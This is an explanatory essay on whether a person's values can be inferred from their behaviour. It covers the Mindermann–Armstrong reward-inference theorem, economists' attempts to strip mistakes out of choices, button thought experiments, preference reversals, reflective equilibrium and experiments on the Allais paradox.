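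We can model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants to do it. The planner, P, turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's intelligence, habits and mistakes. The person's behaviour, π, is a rule for what they do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces it exactly, so that P(R) = π.

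The observer already knows π in full, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so they have nothing left to learn by watching. They want to infer R from π.

Behaviour alone can't identify an agent's values, because every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. For any reward function R and any behaviour π, there is a planner (a rule for turning reward functions into behaviour) that produces π whatever R is.

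A man takes a biscuit whenever one is in reach. He may be a competent biscuit lover, whose reward function gives 1 for taking and 0 for leaving, and whose planner picks the action with the highest reward. He may be a perfectly mistaken biscuit hater, whose reward function gives −1 for taking and 0 for leaving, and whose planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Or he may have a reflex and no goal, with a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that outputs "take the biscuit" regardless of the reward.

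Further experiments won't tell them apart. If we hide the tin, the lover looks for it, and the hater looks just as hard because he is mistaken about this too. We can also build as much searching as we like into the reflex. We took the blue-shooting robot's firing at a hologram as evidence that it didn't want less blue, but only because we assumed that anything that did would have acted more sensibly.

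A friend who wants to give the man what he really wants has no safe choice. Suppose a day with biscuits is worth 1 to the lover and −1 to the hater, and a day without is worth −1 to the lover and 1 to the hater. If the friend fills the tin for a hater, the hater ends up 2 worse off than he could have been. If the friend tosses a coin, the lover and the hater each end up 1 worse off on average. Mindermann and Armstrong adapt a general result of this kind, that whatever the friend does is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function compatible with the man's behaviour.

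### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most people will say that the hater hypothesis is silly and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists routinely solve similar problems this way. Infinitely many curves fit any set of measurements, and scientists choose a simple one.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure an account's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that specifies a planner and reward function compatible with the man's behaviour is a million bits long. A slightly longer program can run that planner on that reward function and output his behaviour. We can turn this into an account of him as a reflex by setting the reward to zero. To describe him as a lover, we give a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward. Reversing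 both signs describes him as a hater, because whatever he does then gets -1 and the planner picks the lowest reward. Each step adds only a few lines of code, so all three accounts are close to the shortest possible length, however complicated the man is.

If we assume that the man wanted to do everything he did, we have to conclude that he wanted to lose his keys and mispronounce his boss's name. A more sensible account is that he loves his children, quite likes biscuits and is bad at remembering where he put things. But if we reverse both his preferences and the way he acts on them, we get a man who hates his children and acts against his own wishes. That account fits the same behaviour and is about as complex.

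So far this shows that the absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible account is noticeably more complicated, in which case choosing the simplest account would mean choosing a wrong one. Their main reason is that a sensible account has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one well-known experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to specify by how much, for whom, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd accounts don't need any of this, because none of them contains an interesting mistake.

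One critic answered that the same argument would rule out physics. We could describe the universe by an empty starting point and a single law that everything which happens will happen, and that description is hardly longer than the best one. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The critic added that the paper doesn't rule out that the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, with the absurd ones built on top of it. Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding π. Splitting π into wants and mistakes is a further step, and nobody has found a short method for it.

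The critic seems right that this half of the argument is unproved, but the sign-flipped accounts make that matter less. A program that picks the lowest number needn't be longer than one that picks the highest, so length gives us no good reason to think that the man loves his children rather than hates them. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann's fuller version of the same paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), has an appendix sketching a proof that the problem remains when the measure includes running time as well as length.

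### Assumptions that would settle it

The theorem puts no limits on the planner, and adding some is the easiest way to escape its conclusion. We all assume that other people are roughly competent at getting what they want, so we usually take a man running for a bus to be trying to catch it. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting rationally and watching people can't establish them. They point out that people's judgements of each other often agree, so people must share many of these assumptions, though not all. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about what was rational when someone argues with them.

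Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational: they make random slips, but the better an action is for them, the more often they choose it. This assumption rules out the hater, but it also makes a repeated mistake look like a desire, as with the three-year-olds who kept pointing at the larger tray of treats.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a nearly perfect planner's behaviour fixes their reward function only up to a term that depends on the situation they are in. Suppose we add 5 to a man's reward each time he enters the kitchen and subtract 5 each time he leaves. Every visit ends, so the changes cancel (ignoring any discount for delay) and he behaves as before. We therefore can't tell from his behaviour whether he enjoys entering kitchens and dislikes leaving them, or has no feelings about kitchens. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse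 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work in economics and computer science, reports a 2021 proof that this ambiguity nearly disappears if we watch the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. For example, someone who wonders why they keep visiting the office kitchen might learn something from working at home for a month.

People are also still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose mistakes become negligible on average over time. An observer can work out the learner's favourite action in each situation, but in general can work out nothing about how the learner ranks the other actions. If a woman tries everything at a café and settles on the soup, we know it is her favourite, but not whether she would choose the fish or the pie if the soup ran out.

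A longer record won't help if it is the wrong kind. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. If two possible people would leave exactly the same record but should be treated differently, any method that uses only the record has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to rule out one of the two could settle which one it is.

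When someone suggested asking the man whether he likes biscuits, Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour. A perfectly mistaken biscuit hater would say that he loves them. To use his answer as evidence, we have to assume that what people say about their motives tends to be true. This is a much more modest assumption than that people are rational, but Hanson's idea that the mind has a public relations department is a reason not to apply it everywhere.

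We could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand can beat her, but Bob has been betting as though he has it. She decides to call. She may want the money and think she will win, going by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think he will, going by his confidence. If we could see that she decided by calculating the odds, we would know that she wanted the money. This gets round the theorem, which concerns only what people do. But we would have to know which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about Bob, and nothing in a brain is labelled that way.

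Someone examining their own motives can see a little of how they decide, and may notice things that a list of their choices leaves out, such as how long they hesitated. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows why this could matter. The paper is about the human comparisons used to train language models, but the example works for any choices. Suppose a man would, on careful thought, rank visiting his mother above watching a film, and the film above tidying the flat. He chooses his mother over the film 60 per cent of the time, his mother over tidying 60 per cent of the time, and the film over tidying 88 per cent of the time. The majority choice in each pair matches his considered ranking. But if he faces each pair a hundred times, he chooses his mother in 120 of the 200 comparisons that include her and the film in 128 of the 200 that include it, so the standard statistical method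 ranks the film first.

This is because the film's advantage over tidying is obvious, while the advantage of seeing his mother is easy to miss on a tired evening. When someone picks each of two options about equally often, the options may matter about equally to them, or they may have hardly thought about the difference. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate what people value from what they attend to and what they do by default.

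Response times may help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experimenters knew the right answers to these judgements about angles, so we can't assume that hesitating over whether to visit one's mother works the same way.

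*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using the connections among a person's values to infer values that her behaviour hasn't shown. If a woman values her health and believes that walking is good for it, we can infer that she has some reason to value walking, even if we have never seen her walk. This is helpful for people whose values fit together, but less so for someone asking whether a stray motive belongs with the rest, because the method would tend to leave out whatever doesn't fit.

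### Economists who try to remove the mistakes

Governments face the same problem in practice. If people buy cigarettes and also pay for courses to help them quit, an official who wants to respect their preferences has to decide which purchase to go by.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested in 2009 that economists should say as little as possible about people's minds. Under their rule, as *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) summarises it, a person unambiguously chooses one thing over another if they never choose the second when the first is available. Suppose the dieter takes a biscuit over an apple when the tin is open, but on Friday orders an apple for Monday's snack. The rule then doesn't rank biscuits and apples. If she always takes a fresh biscuit over a stale one, it does rank those. The rule is admirably cautious, but it doesn't help with the very motives that anyone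 would want to test.

To get more out of the rule, Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Their choice doesn't show that they want to be hit. The example is convincing because we know what the visitors believe and where the traffic is. It is much harder to say what the dieter has misunderstood at eleven in the morning, since she knows what is in the biscuit and may be right about how good it will taste.

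*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes how some economists would rely on what people judge to be best when they are free of errors and lapses of self-control. The economist must then decide which moments are lapses. More observations may not help. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for several standard models of imperfect choice, different versions of the same model fit a person's choices equally well, even when we have seen the person choose from every possible menu. Those versions can imply different conclusions about what would be good for the person.

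Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more basic criticism in 2016. They called the project "preference purification" and argued that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which a faulty psychological shell distorts. They asked why anyone should expect to find such preferences once the errors are removed.

Their example is a man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect memory, attention and powers of reasoning, he may still feel like eating whichever food is in front of him. In that case the display hasn't led him into a mistake of logic or fact, and there may be no further truth about whether he prefers cake to fruit.

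This criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, whose rule isn't meant to rank every pair of options and would leave the cake and the fruit unranked, than to anyone who fills that gap by asserting what the man would choose without his biases. Brain scans are unlikely to fill it either. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* warns that high activity in the striatum, a region involved in valuing options, doesn't directly measure how well off someone is, because the activity depends on context just as the choice does.

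The cafeteria example is consistent with people having some settled preferences. The man would presumably rescue his daughter from a fire whichever side of the room she was on. So even if we accept the criticism, we need a way to find out which motives change with the display and which don't.

### Two buttons and a missed chance

Alexander proposed a test for this later in the series that began with his robot. To explain why an urge doesn't deserve the same respect as a goal, he imagined himself on a diet with a biscuit in front of him. He would feel tempted. But if there were only a red button that would transfer a biscuit from the shop to his stomach, he would have no urge to press it. If a green button would remove the temptation, he would press it without hesitating, even though he would then eat fewer biscuits. And if somebody took the biscuit away while he was distracted, he wouldn't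 be upset when he remembered it later.

A boy who wants to be an astronaut answers differently. He would press a button that made him an astronaut but refuse one that removed the desire, because then he would never become an astronaut. If someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry. Alexander concluded that the boy has something like a genuine preference, while the dieter has only a tendency that appears when biscuits are around.

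The green button tests whether a person cares about the thing they want or about being free of the wanting. Someone who is aiming at an outcome usually needs the desire to achieve it. If the boy has a 2 per cent chance of going into space while he wants to and no chance otherwise, he would lose that chance along with the desire, and he should mind. Someone who mainly wants a craving to stop gets what they want whether the craving is satisfied or removed.

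Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still applies to the button test, since pressing a button is also behaviour. A boy who hated the idea of space and got everything backwards would give the same answers. The test works because we assume that people can press the right button when someone explains what it does, which is far easier to accept than the assumption that they always act in their own interests.

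Two readers found harder cases. One pointed out that a heroin user thinks up new ways of getting heroin and changes plans when one fails, so the craving directs them towards an outcome much as the boy's ambition directs him. Yet the same user might gladly press the green button and consider the problem solved, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would, though his willing addict wouldn't.

The other reader hated procrastinating, but avoided trying any cure for it "out of fear they might actually work". Another reader explained that part of them wanted to waste time on the internet, so they avoided anything that would stop them. The habit led them to resist its removal, as a goal would. If the procrastinator had reported only that they hated procrastinating, we would have predicted that they would press the green button, but they already had something close to one and didn't use it.

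Alexander conceded that his model was too simple. It seems to combine at least two questions that often have the same answer: whether a person pursues something flexibly, and whether they want to go on pursuing it. If the answer to both is yes, the motive is a good candidate for a value on most of the standards in the previous section. The heroin user pursues the drug flexibly but may not want to go on doing so. If they don't, we again have to choose a standard. Someone who goes by dispositions will give more weight to the plans than to the button, and Frankfurt would do the reverse.

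The procrastinator is more puzzling, because they say they want to stop but avoid cures. They may value idle time more than they admit, in which case they should perhaps plan to have some. But they might also avoid a cure because they fear it would fail and prove them hopeless, or because they expect it would mean working all the time. It would help to offer a cure that worked on weekdays and left the weekend free.

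The red button test also depends on what the button provides. Alexander's version puts the biscuit straight into his stomach, but hardly anyone eats biscuits just to have them there. A fairer button would provide a warm biscuit and ten quiet minutes to eat it, and some dieters would press it. Similarly, a chess player might refuse a button that awarded her a win and still love chess, because she wanted to play the game. Before using the test, a person has to say what they think the motive is for. If they get that wrong, they will dismiss the motive because they refused a button that offered something else.

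The green button can also mislead. A man with insomnia may want to sleep so badly that it keeps him awake. He should press a button that removes the desire, because he would sleep better without it, but he still values sleep. Other people would refuse any change to their minds just because it was a change.

There is a case for asking about imaginary buttons, although one reader thought them a distraction because nobody has one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a survey of how economists study what populations want, points out that questions about imaginary choices can cover situations that never occur naturally. It also notes a worry that such questions usually leave out details that would matter in a real choice, and describes the economist Charles Manski's proposal to ask people how likely they would be to choose each option. A dieter who says there is a 70 per cent chance that she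 would press the green button has told us more than one who says yes. She can then ask herself what the other 30 per cent depends on, which may be Sundays at her grandmother's.

### Preferences made by the question

All these methods assume that the person has an answer before anyone asks. Experiments on preference reversal suggest this isn't always true. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the effect in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiments in 1979, hoping to show that the effect would vanish under proper controls, but it persisted.

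In a typical experiment, experimenters show people a safe bet with a high chance of a modest prize and a long shot with a low chance of a large one. They ask people which bet they would rather play and, separately, what price they would put on each. In one pair described by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, the safe bet gives an 8 in 9 chance of $4, worth about $3.56 on average, and the long shot gives a 1 in 9 chance of $40, worth about $4.44. According to Tversky and Thaler, 71 per cent chose the safe bet but 67 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, so at least 38 per cent must have done both.

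Someone whose prices conflict with his choices could lose money. Suppose a man prices a long shot at $6 and a safe bet at $3.50, but would rather play the safe bet. We sell him the long shot for $6, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $3.50. Each trade is consistent with his answers, but together they lose him $2.50.

Many psychologists concluded that people construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already have, and that the question affects the result. Asking for a price draws attention to the prizes, which are also in dollars, while asking for a choice makes people more aware that they might win nothing. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found the same pattern outside gambling, with delayed payments. People tended to choose the smaller, earlier sum but put a higher value on the larger, later one. The experimenters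 could also make the reversals disappear by changing the task, which fits the idea that reversals come from the difficulty of particular comparisons.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) argues that economists have drawn too much from these results, because people answer with some randomness and may be more erratic when naming prices than when choosing. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of people firmly prefer the safe bet. They choose it 95 per cent of the time but price it higher only 60 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent prefer the long shot, but they mistakenly choose the safe bet 40 per cent of the time and price it higher 10 per cent of the time. Overall, 73 per cent of choices favour the safe bet but only 40 per cent of prices do, which looks like a reversal even though nobody's preference has changed.

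O'Donoghue and colleagues then re-examined the data. In roughly 70 to 80 per cent of experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when pricing. But only 20 per cent of 323 experiments from the earlier literature gave results that they could statistically distinguish from stable preferences with noise, even under their strictest assumptions. In a second collection of 424 experiments, the figure was 12 per cent.

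The second collection, however, recorded choices and prices from the same people, which permits a sharper test. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow a bell curve, the researchers rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. But choosing made people more cautious in only about half the groups, and pricing did in the other half. The way of asking therefore seems to alter what people prefer, though the famous pattern, in which choosing makes everyone more cautious, may result largely from noise and the particular bets used.

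These were small gambles between options unfamiliar to most people. We shouldn't expect a mother's preference for her child's safety to depend on whether we ask her to choose or to name a price, though she may refuse to name one. For motives in between, a person can try both questions on themselves. A nurse unsure how much Sunday lunch with her family matters to her might ask herself whether she would miss it for a shift that pays £150, and on another day ask what is the least a shift would have to pay for her to take it. If she turns down the £150 but names £90, one of the answers may be a mistake, and she can try both questions again a week later. If the answers keep disagreeing, she may not have had a settled price for Sunday lunch before she started asking.

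## Showing people their inconsistencies and seeing what they revise

The nurse turned down £150 to miss Sunday lunch, but later said she would miss it for £90. She can compare the two answers and decide which one to change, instead of repeatedly asking herself the same questions. We can infer what she values from her decision only if people who notice a conflict between two of their answers tend to keep the one they care about more, which is a fairly modest assumption.

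### Rawls's procedure

John Rawls described a systematic way of doing this, which he called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgements, the ones they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for general principles that account for those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other, and they continue until everything fits. Even Rawls's firmest convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, were only "provisional fixed points", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out.

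Rawls was writing about justice, but people can do the same with their motives. Suppose a man can't bring himself to give away his late father's overcoat, although it doesn't fit him. He sold his father's car within a month and felt nothing. He wonders if he keeps whatever reminds him of his father, but the car reminded him more than the coat does. Next he wonders if he keeps the things his father chose, which fits, because the car came with his father's job. Then his mother mentions that she bought the coat. He can keep the principle if he no longer minds giving the coat away, but he needs a different one if he still does.

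Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method, in which people only make their existing judgements consistent, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from psychology or economics. He doubted that anyone could finish the wide version. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends a more radical version, taken from Michael DePaul. They argue that only making existing judgements consistent assumes we begin with as much of the truth as we'll ever have. They would let people abandon judgements they once held firmly, and would count experiences as well as arguments. In Knight's example, a white middle-class man watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women to make up for his narrow experience.

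Rawls also suggested leaving out judgements that a person makes with hesitation. Knight objects, and would have the person include them all and weigh them. In Knight's example, one principle agrees with ten of a woman's judgements, all hesitant, and a rival agrees with only one, which she is sure of. If she discards the hesitant judgements at the start, only the rival has any support left. Knight's approach seems right for motives too, since a wish to start singing again may be faint only because she has neglected it for years.

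Some philosophers doubt that principles are needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which a person's judgements, from the most particular to the most general, need only agree with each other. The man with the overcoat might then keep it without finding his rule, provided keeping it doesn't conflict with anything else he thinks.

### Bob's sentences

In his post *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Alexander imagines asking Bob what prison sentence would be fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years. Once Bob has forgotten the conversation, Alexander asks about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and Bob says five years. Bob gives the same answers when asked again later, so they aren't slips. If someone then shows him both answers, he could say that poor people deserve harsher sentences than rich people. More likely, he'll say he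 must have been prejudiced and revise his answers to give the bigger theft a longer sentence.

Alexander guesses that Bob imagines the crime, notices how unpleasant it feels, and picks a punishment that feels about equally unpleasant. With enough patience we could write a formula that predicts his answers. It might need terms for the thief's wealth, the amount stolen, how much Bob has eaten in the past six hours and whether his team won recently. By the standards of the economists in the previous section, this formula could reasonably count as Bob's preference.

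Alexander is reluctant to call the formula a preference, because Bob would be horrified to see it. As in the green button example, Bob would even choose brain surgery to get rid of the formula, though it would then never be satisfied again. Alexander prefers to say that Bob has several tendencies: one to say ten years in the homeless man's case, another to say five in the fund manager's, and others towards fairness, compassion and consistency. Bob endorses the last group much more strongly, so he changes the sentences to fit them. Alexander thinks a tendency that survives this sort of adjustment is about as close to a preference as anyone will get.

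A tendency can survive reflection without being a preference. One reader imagined having a reflex to slap himself whenever he saw red. He might decide that he shouldn't and still be unable to stop, however much he thought about it, but nobody would call the reflex his preference. So the test must be whether Bob still endorses the tendency after thinking about it.

Other readers defended Bob's original answers. One suggested that the setting had distorted Bob's sense of the amounts, because a million dollars sounds small next to a hedge fund and a thousand sounds large next to a homeless man. Another, who worked at a hedge fund, pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob pictured the same thing, his answers partly reflected a reasonable belief that violent crime is worse. Before he apologises for his prejudice, someone should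 tell him that neither thief used violence and ask him again, because otherwise he may discard a value along with the mistake.

Bob also can't work out what to change just by noticing the conflict. He could cut the homeless man's sentence from ten years to two, or raise the fund manager's from five to twenty. Either change would make the two sentences consistent, so he has to consult something else, such as what he thinks prison is for.

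Dai noticed that people use "reflective equilibrium" in two senses. Philosophers usually mean a temporary fit among someone's judgements, which the next good argument may upset. Many writers on LessWrong mean the stable state a person would reach after considering every argument, though Dai doubted that everyone has exactly one such state. Bob's new sentences are an equilibrium only in the temporary sense, since he may change them again if he reads a book about prisons next month. A claim that someone's values are whatever they would endorse in the final state is much harder to check than it looks, because we can observe people reaching only temporary equilibria.

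### The Allais choices

The conflict that researchers have studied most closely comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who devised it around the time of a conference on risk in Paris in 1952. He offered people two choices, with prizes in francs:

- A gives 100 million for certain. B gives a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
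- C gives an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and otherwise nothing. D gives a 10 per cent chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B because they would hate to risk a certain fortune. They also choose D over C because 10 and 11 per cent feel much the same and 500 million is a lot more than 100 million. Each choice seems sensible, but together they break the independence axiom, one of the consistency conditions economists use to derive a utility function.

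The axiom requires that adding the same chance of something else to both options not change which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. In symbols, if someone prefers p to q, then for any r and any probability α above zero, they should prefer αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

To see the conflict, let L be a lottery with a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million and a 1 in 11 chance of nothing. An 11 per cent chance of playing L gives a 10 per cent chance of 500 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. A is then an 11 per cent chance of 100 million plus an 89 per cent chance of 100 million, and B is an 11 per cent chance of playing L plus the same 89 per cent chance of 100 million. C is the same as A, and D the same as B, except that the 89 per cent chance is of nothing. By the axiom, someone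 who prefers 100 million to L should choose A and C, and someone who prefers L should choose B and D.

The same thing happens if we try to assign utilities. Let nothing be worth 0. Choosing A over B means that u(100) is greater than 0.89u(100) + 0.10u(500), so 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500). Choosing D over C means that 0.10u(500) is greater than 0.11u(100). No numbers satisfy both. (The argument does assume that people treat a lottery inside a lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds, which some may not.)

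*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) shows that Allais was interested in what he called the rational man rather than the real man. He thought that if careful, prudent people choose A and D, then the axiom can't be a requirement of rationality. Economists often cite his example as evidence that people are less rational than the theory supposes, which is nearly the opposite of what he meant.

Leonard Savage, a statistician whose theory of choice used a closely related principle, also chose A and D. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described how he then talked himself out of it by imagining that he was drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets.

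| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 500 million | nothing |

If he drew a ticket from 12 to 100, A would pay the same as B, and C the same as D. So he looked only at the first eleven tickets, where A is the same as C and B is the same as D. He found he preferred the certain money on those tickets, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error".

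Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to have a radio fitted, since the total of $2,228.41 hardly seems different. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. The comparison is a good one, because most of us recognise the mistake. But Savage had a theory to protect, which gave him more reason than anyone to revise, so it would be rash to conclude much from his revision alone.

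### Asking people to look again

Several researchers have since tried Savage's exercise on people with less at stake. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people a version of the Allais choices. He then showed them two written answers, supposedly from other participants, and asked which they agreed with and why. One answer defended the axiom and the other defended the attraction of certainty. Finally, he interviewed them face to face and reported that they moved towards the axiom as they talked. But as Mongin says, a participant may easily take the experimenter's explanation as a hint about the right answer.

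In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had participants choose a second time instead of interviewing them. Each of the 29 participants chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. After reading the argument, 17 of the 29 either kept A and D or switched to them. A new group then rated the two arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but to choose as the axiom requires. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two results and drew no overall conclusion.

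In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to rate general rules from 0 to 10. Ten made Allais-type choices that agreed entirely with the axiom, yet on average those ten rated a rule about preferring certainty higher than the axiom. So people whose choices fit a principle don't always make them because they believe in it.

All these experiments used imaginary choices or small groups. The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck ran a larger one with real money, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). First, 110 people, mostly students, decided which of several rules they wanted to follow. Six were standard axioms, including independence, and another six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, you prefer the third to the first". If the decision to adopt a rule counted for payment, the rule would determine one of the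 participant's choices. Participants then chose between lotteries that tend to produce violations. When their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they saw the rule and the choices together. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

About 85 per cent of participants adopted each standard axiom, and about 10 per cent adopted its opposite. Adopting an axiom didn't make people more likely to obey it, and 75 per cent of those who adopted independence broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence on 500 people online. The table shows what participants did when they saw a conflict, as percentages of all conflicts.

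| Rule broken | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left as they were | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31 | 24 | 40 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31 | 22 | 41 | 6 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim that all are. The top row fits Savage's view. The bottom two fit it less well, because people online changed their choices to fit independence no more often than they changed them to fit its opposite, a rule that hardly anyone could want to follow. Some of them may have just been agreeing with whatever rule was on the screen. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped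 independence (36 per cent against 17), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, and independence was not one of them. The first is transitivity, the rule against preferences that go round in a circle. The second requires someone who picks an option from three to still pick it when one of the other two is removed. They repeated the experiment for this second axiom with 451 new participants and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller.

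People who break independence may not mean to. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence for independence, but they found none for dominance either, which is the rule that one should take an option if its chances of reaching any given amount are at least as good as the other's, and sometimes better. It's hard to think of a value that would lead anyone to reject better odds of more money. Yet Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 49 per cent of their conflicts with dominance unresolved. Many of them had probably failed to see how the rule applied, or were tired. So when a person looks at a conflict and changes nothing, we can't assume they have thought about their choice and stand by it.

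A recent repetition of Slovic and Tversky's design, with 147 participants and real payments, shows more clearly how arguments change people's choices. Before reading anything, 41 per cent of participants broke the axiom, about equally in the two possible directions. Each participant then read an argument against their own position. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 switched to obeying it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern. The overall share who broke the axiom stayed the same, but 50 people now showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse, which is to gamble when a certain payoff is available and play safe when it isn't.

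These results suggest that the reverse pattern was mostly a mistake, because nobody has a good argument for it and most people dropped it when they noticed it. Allais's pattern seems different, since people adopted it after reading an argument for it. But the experiment also shows that a single argument can easily sway people, since between a third and a half of them gave up their position after reading one paragraph. Someone who wants to know whether they value certainty could read both arguments and come back to the question a week later. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to find out whether people break such axioms deliberately, so we still have much to learn about the effects of longer reflection.

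Mongin suggests an improvement that people could also try on themselves. Participants would make choices, rate some general rules, and then make new choices. He would give most weight to those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorsed. A 2017 doctoral thesis did roughly this and found that more of these participants endorsed a rule favouring certainty than endorsed the axiom. Mongin thinks the result needs checking with a wider set of rules.

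### Caring about certainty

The philosopher Lara Buchak has given the fullest defence of people who choose A and D. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a person can reasonably care about a gamble's overall structure, including how bad its worst outcome is, and not just its average outcome.

In Buchak's theory, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus the value of each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the chance itself. Buchak allows other weights, and a cautious person might use the square of the chance. Suppose nothing is worth 0, 100 million is worth 1 and 500 million is worth 2. A is then worth 1. B gives a 99 per cent chance of at least 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of a further 400 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, and she chooses A. C is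 worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so she chooses D. With ordinary weights, B would have been worth 1.09, and she would have chosen B and D.

Buchak thinks it's up to each person how much weight to give the worst outcomes, just as it's up to them how much they like money. She doesn't require squaring or claim that everyone should be cautious. If she is right, Savage's correction was a change of attitude, and he didn't have to make it.

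Critics reply that such a person will end up disagreeing with herself. Suppose she has chosen A and D, and someone tells her that in both cases the ticket is between 1 and 11. A now gives the same prizes as C, and B the same as D, so whichever prizes she prefers, she'll want to swap one of her choices. If she pays a small fee to swap, she has paid for something she could have had for nothing. Her defenders can say that she should anticipate this and either stick to her plan or refuse to look at the ticket. That works, but it's odd to have to turn down free information.

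A different defence of choosing A and D appeals to regret. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows they gave up a fortune. Someone who picks D and draws ticket 1 also gets nothing, but they probably never expected to win. If we treat these as different outcomes, the two "nothing" entries under ticket 1 no longer match, and A and D don't conflict. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* lists avoiding regret as an example of a true preference that might explain violations, and contrasts it with a blurred perception of the probabilities.

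Economists made the same move for the dinner guest who left the last apple. But anyone can make any choices consistent by describing the outcomes finely enough. Bob could say that a theft he hears about when he's hungry is a different crime. So we need to check whether someone is describing the outcomes honestly, and one way would be to ask what they'd choose if they could never find out which ticket they had drawn. If they would then take B, they were avoiding a feeling. They may still decide that peace of mind matters a great deal to them, but it's a different value from certainty, and it gives them no reason to choose A for somebody else who will never learn the result.

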